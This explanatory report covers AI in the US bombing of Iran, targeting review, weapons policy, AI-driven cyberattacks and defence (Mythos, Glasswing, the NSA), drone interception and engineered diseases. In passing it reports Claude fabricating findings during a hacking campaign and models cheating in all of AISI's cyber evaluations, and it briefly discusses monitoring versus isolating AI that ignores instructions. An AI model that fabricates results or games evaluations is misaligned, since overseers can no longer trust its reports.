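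AI's part in the error is much less certain. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that it was probably a human error of a kind common in war. But by September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry had told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI contributed, along with staffing cuts and outdated imagery, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline goes further than Bloomberg's reporting, which listed AI as one cause among several.

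*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the American coverage, reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence.

The March and September accounts can both be true. People had entered the wrong label years earlier, and staff may then have assumed that the software had checked it. The September account deserves more weight because it draws on people inside the inquiry, but they are anonymous. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the claim about overreliance remains an allegation.

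The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, including the one at Minab. Together, the strikes killed at least 178 civilians, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The investigators' finding is not a court conviction, and it doesn't show that AI caused either strike.

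### When human approval stops meaning much

A person can approve a target and still contribute almost nothing to the decision. If the military struck 1,000 targets in a day and one officer had to approve them all without a break, the officer would have about 86 seconds for each. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that Maven has since raised the pace to 5,000 targets in a day, which would leave about 17 seconds for each.

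| Targets a day | Targets an hour | Time for each with one reviewer | Time for each with ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (average over 38 days) | 14 | 4 min 13 s | 42 min |
| 1,000 (first day) | 42 | 1 min 26 s | 14 min 24 s |
| 5,000 (claimed pace) | 208 | 17 s | 2 min 53 s |

The numbers of reviewers are assumptions, and the times cover only the final check. Planners study many fixed targets, such as airbases, long before a war. Still, if a proper check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets a day would require 21 people reviewing at all times, and 5,000 would require 104. A military that lists targets faster without adding reviewers has reduced human control, even if its rules stay the same.

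More time for review wouldn't necessarily have saved the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers working from old information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. They needed a source outside the target file, such as recent satellite images to compare with the old ones.

So a system like Maven can serve as both support and a weapon in a single day. It supports a commander who has twenty minutes to consider a radar station as a target, after an analyst has checked it against that week's images. It does much more than support the same commander if he or she approves a compound as a target in a minute, based on an entry that nobody has reopened in years.

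People also tend to defer to machines when nobody is rushing them. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments in which volunteers made simulated drone strike decisions. The volunteers saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. The task was deliberately hard and the volunteers were not trained targeting staff, so the effect may not be the same size in a military headquarters.

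Experience with AI affects how much people trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, some of whom had advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make some officers too trusting.

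### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires a design that leaves the people in charge of a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not require a human in the loop, a person who must approve each attack, though many people believe it does. A commander might meet the standard by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. According to Just Security, the United States explained in 2016 that it had kept the wording vague on purpose because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

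The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or its operator selects the target. Autonomous weapons select their own, though a person can step in and stop the "operator-supervised" ones. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but it may use AI to find possible targets, prioritise them and steer towards them.

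A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. In a difficult example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks. The commander chose those tanks, but the drones would have to decide which vehicles in the area belonged to the original group.

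Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon can stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or prompt an operator for instructions if it can't. They also check plans for realistic testing, and lawyers review the weapon. A major change to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review.

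Several kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

Many drone interceptors would fall under the exemption for local defense. The directive does not apply at all to mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber weapons. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

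The directive sets out how officials can approve fully autonomous offensive weapons, and does not ban them. Just Security suggests that, on a natural reading, it means the US military does not currently authorise such weapons, which may be true in practice.

The directive barely applies to Maven. It excludes systems that are not weapons, and a missile that flies to a target an operator has selected is at most semi-autonomous, whether the operator took an hour or ten seconds to select it. The directive's requirement for human judgment does cover semi-autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could use it to set a minimum standard of review without defining a new category of weapon. NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026, which gave the Pentagon a chance to set that standard. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

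### The case for using AI in war

The argument from speed is strongest for moving targets. A mobile missile launcher may be gone within the hour, and if analysts need a day to find it and get approval to strike, it can fire first. Speed also protects American crews, as Conley's example shows. Uncrewed machines can take risks that soldiers would otherwise face.

Supporters can also argue that AI would make strikes more precise, and Minab offers evidence on both sides. The school had a website, a new wall and a separate entrance. A system built to look for such signs could have raised an alarm, and it could have checked every target on the list, which no human team had time to do. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. He also warned that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which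 merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

AI could therefore provide precision, but there is little evidence that it has. Shabibi examined US operations in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The analysis can't show that Maven increased civilian harm either, because the number of strikes that used it is still classified. The same secrecy makes it hard for the Pentagon's supporters to prove that AI saves civilian lives.

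Feldstein objects that one tired analyst may misjudge a handful of buildings, but a design flaw in a system that combines intelligence for everyone can affect thousands of recommendations. Testing is the obvious remedy, but Kane and Chaudhry, who support faster adoption, argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to do enough of it. Its January strategy required units to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. In May the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Kane and Chaudhry add that poor testing can defeat the purpose of fast adoption, since operators learn to avoid a tool whose failures nobody understands.

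People who work in national security see both large benefits and serious risks. Between April and July, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, 87 per cent of whom had worked for the US government. Asked where AI offered the military most, 73 per cent chose cyber defence and 61 per cent intelligence analysis. Only 2 per cent saw no significant opportunities. Of those surveyed, 93 per cent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, so they were not typical officers. The survey was also supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

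The respondents' greatest military worry was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could control, which 62 per cent ranked among their top three risks. Fully autonomous weapons that kill without authorisation came second. While 96 per cent wanted only humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, just 56 per cent wanted a red line against AI killing without human authorisation. That red line wouldn't address their main worry about speed, because an officer who approves a target in 17 seconds has still authorised the strike.

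## Is AI needed to defend computer networks against AI?

The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues chose cyber defence more often than any other military use of AI as the one with the most to offer. The usual argument for it has three premises:

1. AI makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper.
2. Human defenders can't keep pace with those attacks.
3. Only AI of comparable ability can close the gap.

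If all three are true, defenders need frontier models of their own. The argument is strong for finding flaws in software before attackers do, but much weaker for installing repairs on millions of machines, which is the slowest part of defence.

### Have attacks become faster and cheaper?

The best-documented case is a 2025 campaign by Chinese state-backed hackers against about thirty targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the company's model, Claude, did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, peaking at several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

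Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting login details that didn't work and discoveries that turned out to be public information, so the hackers had to spend some of the time they had saved checking its results. This whole account comes from Anthropic, which could see only what happened on its own service.

The campaign ended when Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts over ten days and warned the targets. Its investigators used Claude to sort through the data, so AI helped the defence. But the hackers were stopped because they lost access to the model, and cutting off access works only against attackers who rent a model from someone else.

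Controlled tests give a better measure of ability. AISI, the British testing institute, built a simulated company network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to take it over in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from UK AISI and CAISI, gives the latest results, for a Chinese model from Moonshot AI.

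| Model | Results published | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 |

AI agents also make more progress when given more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models and found that each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same gain in performance, with no plateau. On single tasks, AI can be far faster than human experts. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how an unfamiliar program operated, a job that AISI said could take an expert about 12 hours.

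These tests support the claim that AI speeds up attacks, but they provide little evidence about whether human defenders can keep pace, because the simulated network had no defenders. Models faced no consequences for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route through the network existed. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. The scores are also in some doubt because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

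Cost is harder to judge. In April, Bowley (2026) calculated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert would still do the 32-step attack more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview. This was a reasonable objection, since the model failed seven times in ten. By July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the price of a full attempt at about $85 with two older Claude models and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these three could reliably finish the attack, so we can't tell from these prices what a successful one costs. But attempts are now so cheap that a criminal could try a thousand networks and wouldn't need to succeed often.

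### Claude Mythos and the defenders' head start

If attackers and defenders can use the same model, one option is to give it to the defenders first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

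Some of the flaws the model found were very old. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

Anthropic said it restricted the model because no company, itself included, had safeguards good enough to stop people misusing such a model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more critical in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He called the programme a fantastic public relations move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without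 seeing the details.

Mythos Preview was ahead in AISI's April test, where it became the first model to complete the 32-step attack. But that test measures how well models attack networks, and Schneier was talking about finding flaws in code. The lead was also short. GPT-5.5 completed the same attack within a month, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

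Open-weight models matter more here, because their developers can't ban users. AISI found that the best of them performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to publish openly, completed the 32-step attack about three months after AISI reported Mythos Preview's first success, but it was far less reliable. In a separate test on 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

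At least one unauthorised group reportedly got into Mythos despite the restriction, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. Anthropic also widened access itself, announcing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) on 2 June that it would add about 150 more organisations. In October it moved its partners into a programme with three levels of access, which any qualifying security team can apply to join. The restriction probably gave defenders a few months to make repairs, and its value depends on what they repaired.

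### Finding flaws is no longer the slow part

AI systems could find and repair software flaws before Mythos existed, at least in a contest. In August 2025, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Seven teams had built systems to find and fix the flaws, and these systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest.

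Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 repairs for them. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 flaws in real software, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

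Outside a contest, somebody has to confirm that a flaw is real, the program's maintainers have to accept the repair, and then every user has to install it. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), shows how much of this work stalls. The company had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the repairs up to that date. Garrity (2026) checked the figures again in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the project was almost five months old.

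| Stage | 22 May 2026 | Almost five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last cell has two numbers because Anthropic's dashboard and its detailed ledger did not match. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, could not reconcile them. By either number, fewer than 2 per cent of the possible flaws had a known fix.

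That percentage makes the programme look worse than it was, because not every finding is a dangerous flaw. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview rated as serious, and judged about 91 per cent to be real but only 62 per cent to be serious. Among the flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Anthropic may also have missed some repairs, since not all are announced.

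Even so, human attention is scarce. To check a finding, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. By 22 May they had checked only a small share of the findings, and 1,129 of the 1,596 reported flaws had gone to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request. The maintainers, often volunteers, need two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw. They were already receiving many poor bug reports written with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

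Organisations that own their code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Model quality can't explain this difference, since the weaker model was used for far more repairs. The businesses had staff who could change the code without asking anyone else.

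There is less evidence about whether attackers exploited the flaws that Mythos found. The categories Garrity lists track flaws from discovery to repair but don't record attacks, so the public figures can't show how many break-ins the programme prevented or how many happened while reports were unanswered.

### The exposure window

Attackers can study a published fix to learn what flaw it corrects, then attack machines that don't have it yet. The exposure window is the time between when a working attack exists and when the fix is installed.

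Suppose 10,000 machines need a fix, and attackers have an exploit, a working method of attack, one day after the fix is released. Administrators install the fix steadily, so the number of machines without it halves every 30 days. About 9,770 machines are still vulnerable when the exploit is ready, 5,000 are vulnerable 30 days after the release, and 1,250 after 90 days.

The average exposure per machine is (h ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−d/h) days, where h is the time it takes to patch half the machines and d is the day the exploit is ready. Here the average is 42 days. The table shows how it changes when attackers develop the exploit, or defenders patch, at a different speed.

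| Exploit ready after | Half the machines patched after | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 22 days |
| 1 day | 30 days | 42 days |
| 1 day | 60 days | 86 days |
| 1 day | 15 days | 21 days |
| 1 day | 3 days | 3 days |

If AI cuts attackers' preparation from 30 days to one, the time machines are exposed roughly doubles. Defenders can offset that by patching twice as fast. Finding the flaw sooner doesn't shorten the exposure, because it starts when the fix comes out. If a defender uses AI to find a flaw in an hour instead of a month, the average machine is still exposed for 42 days, just earlier.

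Faster discovery does help in two situations. If developers find and fix a flaw before releasing a program, users are never exposed to it. Defenders can also fix flaws in released programs before attackers discover them and exploit them while no one else knows about them.

But faster discovery can also leave machines exposed for longer. Administrators usually test a fix before installing it, because a faulty one can take down the system. Anthropic reports that a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. If the extra work of handling more patches doubled the time needed to patch half the machines, average exposure would rise from 42 days to 86.

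### Does AI favour attack or defence in the long run?

The offence-defence balance is how hard attacking is compared with defending, at a given level of technology and spending. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that a technology which at first helps attackers can come to help defenders as both sides invest more in it. Attackers gain when investment is low, because defenders leave many gaps. As investment grows, defenders may cover nearly all the gaps, so attackers find nothing new by spending more. The paper applies this argument to the search for software flaws, among other examples.

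Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share p of them. The attacker can use the flaws that it has found and the defender hasn't, which number 100 × p × (1 − p) on average. That is 9 flaws if each side finds 10 per cent, 25 if each finds 50 per cent, and 9 again if each finds 90 per cent.

This assumes that defenders repair everything they find. If they repair only a fraction f, the attacker is left with 100 × p × (1 − f × p):

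| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half | Defenders fix a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 82 |

In this model, the balance shifts towards defence only if defenders fix more than half of the vulnerabilities they find. Below that, better tools for both sides keep helping the attacker. Mozilla is near the left of the table, and many open-source projects are still near the right.

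The model overstates the danger in one way, because two sides with similar tools tend to find the same flaws first, which leaves the attacker with fewer flaws that only it knows about. It also understates the danger, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Anthropic expects software to end up far safer than it is today, after a risky period in which people find flaws quickly but fix them slowly. That is plausible, but it depends on a lot of tedious maintenance work, which better AI models don't guarantee.

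### How the NSA has reportedly used Mythos

The NSA defends government networks and breaks into foreign ones, and it has reportedly used Mythos for both. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency had Mythos even though the Pentagon, its parent department, was trying to cut Anthropic off. The NSA first tried the model on its own systems, then tested it on Microsoft's, and later began exploring offensive operations, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes reports from early June that the agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for future attacks.

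Much of what is known about Mythos and offensive operations comes from one Financial Times report with unnamed sources, and retellings of it differ. Semafor wrote that the NSA was apparently using Mythos for offensive purposes, which goes further than "exploring". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model. Tom's Hardware noted that the sources didn't know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. The reports are reasonable evidence that the NSA was preparing to use Mythos for attack, but they don't establish that the agency used it to break into any particular network.

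The same search for flaws serves both repair and intrusion, so nobody had to build a separate tool for attack. When the NSA finds a flaw in a product that both the US and a rival country use, such as Windows, it has to choose between getting the flaw fixed and using it to break in.

### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

An agency that finds an unknown flaw can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone who installs the fix, including adversaries. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy or attack, which leaves its own country's machines open to anyone else who finds the flaw. The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the risk to the public against the flaw's value for intelligence and military operations. The NSA runs the process's secretariat.

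The NSA's secrecy and computer owners' slow patching were both to blame for the WannaCry attack of May 2017. WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had exploited in secret for years. Hackers obtained the agency's tool and published it in April, and a month later WannaCry had crippled hospitals in Britain. Microsoft had released a fix in March, so the attack mostly hit machines whose owners hadn't installed it.

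There are good arguments for keeping some software flaws secret. The US can use them to get into foreign networks and learn of attacks in advance, which protects people at home. And if a flaw is in software that only Chinese agencies use, disclosing it would help only China.

AI strengthens the case for disclosing flaws in widely used products. Keeping a flaw secret is useful only until others discover it, and rivals with similar models will find the same flaws sooner. Garrity's check gives a small sign of this, since maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before the company reported them. AI also makes a lost flaw easier to replace, so an agency gives up less by disclosing one. But an agency that finds a thousand flaws instead of ten may be tempted to keep more of them secret, and officials who review flaws by discussing each one would struggle with the volume.

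### Defences that need no frontier AI

The third premise, that only comparable AI can close the gap, is the weakest. Many defences work even when nobody knows which flaw an attacker will use. Requiring a second proof of identity makes a stolen password much less useful. Dividing a network into parts limits how far an intruder can get, and offline backups let a hospital recover without paying a ransom. Anthropic and AISI, which both have good reason to take frontier models seriously, recommend basics such as controlling access, configuring systems securely, keeping detailed logs and installing updates. Anthropic points out that some of these measures don't depend on any one patch arriving in time.

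Defenders also have advantages that don't depend on the model. They own the network and can change its layout, and they know what normal activity looks like. In the 2025 campaign, Claude made requests at a rate no human could match, which should stand out in a log if somebody is watching. Simple software can block an account at machine speed when it makes too many requests. It is uncertain how well these measures work against the newest models, and AISI is building test networks with active defences to find out.

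AI comparable to the attacker's is most useful to the people who write widely used software. If an attacker's model can find flaws that older tools miss, a browser maker needs a model about as good to find them first. A water company didn't write the software it runs and usually can't repair it, so it would gain more from a technician who installs updates and disconnects old equipment than from its own copy of Mythos. AI could help that technician test patches and read logs, but this work doesn't obviously need the best model.

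### Should the military or civilians lead?

The security agencies have knowledge that companies lack. The NSA watches foreign hackers abroad and can warn their targets. In October 2026, for example, it joined the FBI and others in publishing advice on how to resist a group linked to the Chinese government (NSA, 2026). Military hackers can also disrupt an attacker's computers overseas, which utilities are not allowed to do.

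But civilians do most of the repair work. Companies and volunteers write the software, and private firms run many of the most important networks. They will report flaws more readily to an office that only fixes them than to one that might keep a few secret. A secret agency is also poorly suited to giving public advice to thousands of small hospitals and banks.

The June 2026 executive order divides the work in roughly this way (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). CISA directs the defence of civilian federal systems, while the Pentagon defends its own networks. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA and others. This puts civilians in charge, with military advice, which suits a problem made up mostly of unrepaired software.

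The weak point of the clearinghouse is the NSA's conflict of interest. The agency looks for flaws to use against China, and it would also advise an office that collects unrepaired flaws from American companies. A binding rule that every flaw reported to the clearinghouse must be sent to the manufacturer and never used in an attack would remove much of this conflict. The NSA could still keep secret the flaws it found itself, subject to the existing review.

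## Is AI needed to defend against drones, engineered diseases and AI acting on its own?

Defenders of computer networks need strong AI to find flaws, but much less AI to install the repairs. People also say that only AI can stop drone swarms, engineered diseases and AI systems that ignore their instructions. The claim is strongest for drones, because defenders may have only seconds to react, but they need a small, specialised model, not a frontier one. Several of the best defences against disease use hardly any AI. Defenders need AI to check the huge volume of work that other AI systems produce, but cutting off a system's internet access stops it more reliably than using a second model to monitor it.

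### How jamming makes drones more autonomous

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. Defenders can cheaply jam the radio signal with a transmitter, which makes the pilot lose control. Attackers have two main ways around this. They can connect the drone to the pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but limits the drone's range and can snag, or they can install software that recognises the target and steers the last stretch without a pilot. As jamming improves, attackers gain more from autonomy, and defenders more often have to destroy the drone with a gun, a missile or another drone.

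Swarms make it hard for a person to approve every shot. Suppose sensors detect 20 drones 1,000 metres away, approaching at 50 metres a second. The drones will arrive in 20 seconds. If an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, there is time to approve shots at only four of them.

| Drone speed | Detection distance | Warning time | Approvals per operator | Operators needed for 20 drones |
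|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 1,000 m | 20 s | 4 | 5 |
| 50 m/s | 5,000 m | 100 s | 20 | 1 |
| 150 m/s | 1,000 m | 7 s | 1 | 20 |
| 150 m/s | 5,000 m | 33 s | 6 | 4 |

Real operators would have less time than the table suggests, because it leaves out the interceptor's flight time. But the table also shows that there are remedies other than autonomy, since detecting the drones five times further away helps one operator as much as adding four more. An officer could also declare everything in a certain block of airspace hostile and let the machines choose the order of attack. The officer would have less control than when approving each shot, but would still decide when and where the machines shoot.

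Haste is easier to justify in defending against drones than in the bombing of Iran, where US commanders chose how many targets to strike each day and could have slowed down. The defenders of a base don't control the pace of a drone attack.

### What Ukraine's results show

Russia now sends jet-powered versions of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone. They can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). That leaves time for little more than one five-second approval.

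Ukraine has automated part of its defence against drones. In June, the news agency UNN reported that a Ukrainian developer had automated 95 per cent of drone interception and tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region. The figure covers the process from launch to destruction, according to the broadcaster 24 Kanal. A person may still approve the attack, since that decision could be part of the other 5 per cent. More than a dozen AI-guided gun turrets near Kyiv also fire at jet drones on their final approach, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026).

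Ukraine's overall results have been good but uneven. Kossov (2026) reported in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that the rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March. By late September, President Zelensky put the average in large attacks at 70 per cent for standard drones and 57 per cent for jet-powered ones. Two days later, Ukraine stopped 254 of 285 drones in twelve hours, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). That included 146 of 174 jet-powered drones, or 84 per cent, and 97 per cent of the rest. The other 31 drones still got through, and a single day's results don't establish a trend.

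None of these figures separates AI's contribution from that of guns, missiles and jamming. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, said the remaining problem with the new interceptors was mainly mass production. If each interceptor can be used only once, a country with 50 of them can stop at most 50 drones, however good its recognition software is.

### The Pentagon's counter-drone guidance

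In autumn 2026, the Pentagon responded to the drone threat mainly by trying to speed up approvals. On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster deployment of counter-drone equipment at bases, critical infrastructure and other sites in the United States. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reported that officials had 30 days to review how they handle requests for radio frequencies. A single approval process would cut the wait for permission to run tested software from months to days or weeks. A joint task force would also collect hazard assessments so that each weapon safety review wouldn't have to start from scratch.

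Under the corrected guidance of 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Some of this is overdue, since it makes little sense for a base to wait months for a radio frequency while unknown drones fly over it. But nothing in Vincent's account suggests that officials must also report a risk when they approve a faulty system. Neither report mentions a rule on how much an interceptor may do without human approval.

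Ukraine's experience is a poor guide to whether the US should let machines decide what to shoot down at home. A fast object heading for Kyiv during a raid is almost certainly hostile, but an object near an airbase in Virginia might be a hobbyist's camera drone or a medical helicopter, and anything shot down may land on someone's house. The case for letting machines decide is much weaker when defenders have time to check and mistakes would harm their own citizens.

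### Is an autonomous interceptor a weapon or a shield?

An autonomous interceptor counts as AI-weaponised defence, but it can also be a shield if its design largely limits it to defence. A gun turret fixed beside a power station can fire only at nearby targets. A flying interceptor is harder to classify because it is itself a small attack drone, and with different recognition software it might be able to attack a truck.

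An interceptor drone's owner could program it not to dive below a certain height, leave a set area or attack anything but another drone. With these limits, it can accurately be called a shield, but the owner can usually remove them with a software update. Directive 3000.09's exemption from senior review makes sense for interceptors whose limits inspectors have checked, but changing those limits should require the review.

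### Engineered diseases

An attacker who wants to start an epidemic has to make a pathogen as well as design one. AI can explain biology and suggest designs, but it can't by itself grow a virus in a laboratory. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the difference between designing a pathogen and making one matters.

In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories, expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3, which is now well out of date, scored 44 per cent. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether 153 beginners could carry out a series of laboratory tasks of the kind needed to build a virus. Half could use AI models and half had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core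 tasks.

So a model can beat experts in an exam without turning a beginner into a competent virologist. The trial doesn't rule out that AI gives beginners some help, since the percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Today's models are also much stronger than those of mid-2025, so the trial's reassuring result is less likely to still hold than the worrying exam result. The trial also didn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the hands-on skills.

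AI can help defend against engineered diseases in two main ways. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage and use AI to pick out anything new or apparently engineered. AI can propose vaccines and drugs. If cases double every six days and AI brings a vaccine forward by 30 days, the outbreak is 32 times smaller when vaccination starts. But design is often not the slow part. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, without a frontier model. American regulators authorised it that December, after trials.

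Several other defences barely need AI:

- **Screening DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works only if nearly all suppliers do it, because an attacker will look for one that doesn't.
- **Clean air.** Ventilation and filters remove airborne germs whether or not anyone has identified them.
- **Protective equipment.** Reusable respirators can keep nurses, power station staff and delivery drivers at work before a vaccine exists.

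Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If clean air and respirators block 70 per cent of those infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. These measures work before anyone has identified the pathogen, which is a considerable advantage against an engineered one.

Defenders may come to need more AI for DNA screening. In a study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their genetic sequences looked unfamiliar, and screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. But the study is still a good example of AI weakening a simple defence and of defenders repairing it in time, because the researchers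 told the companies about the flaw before they told the public.

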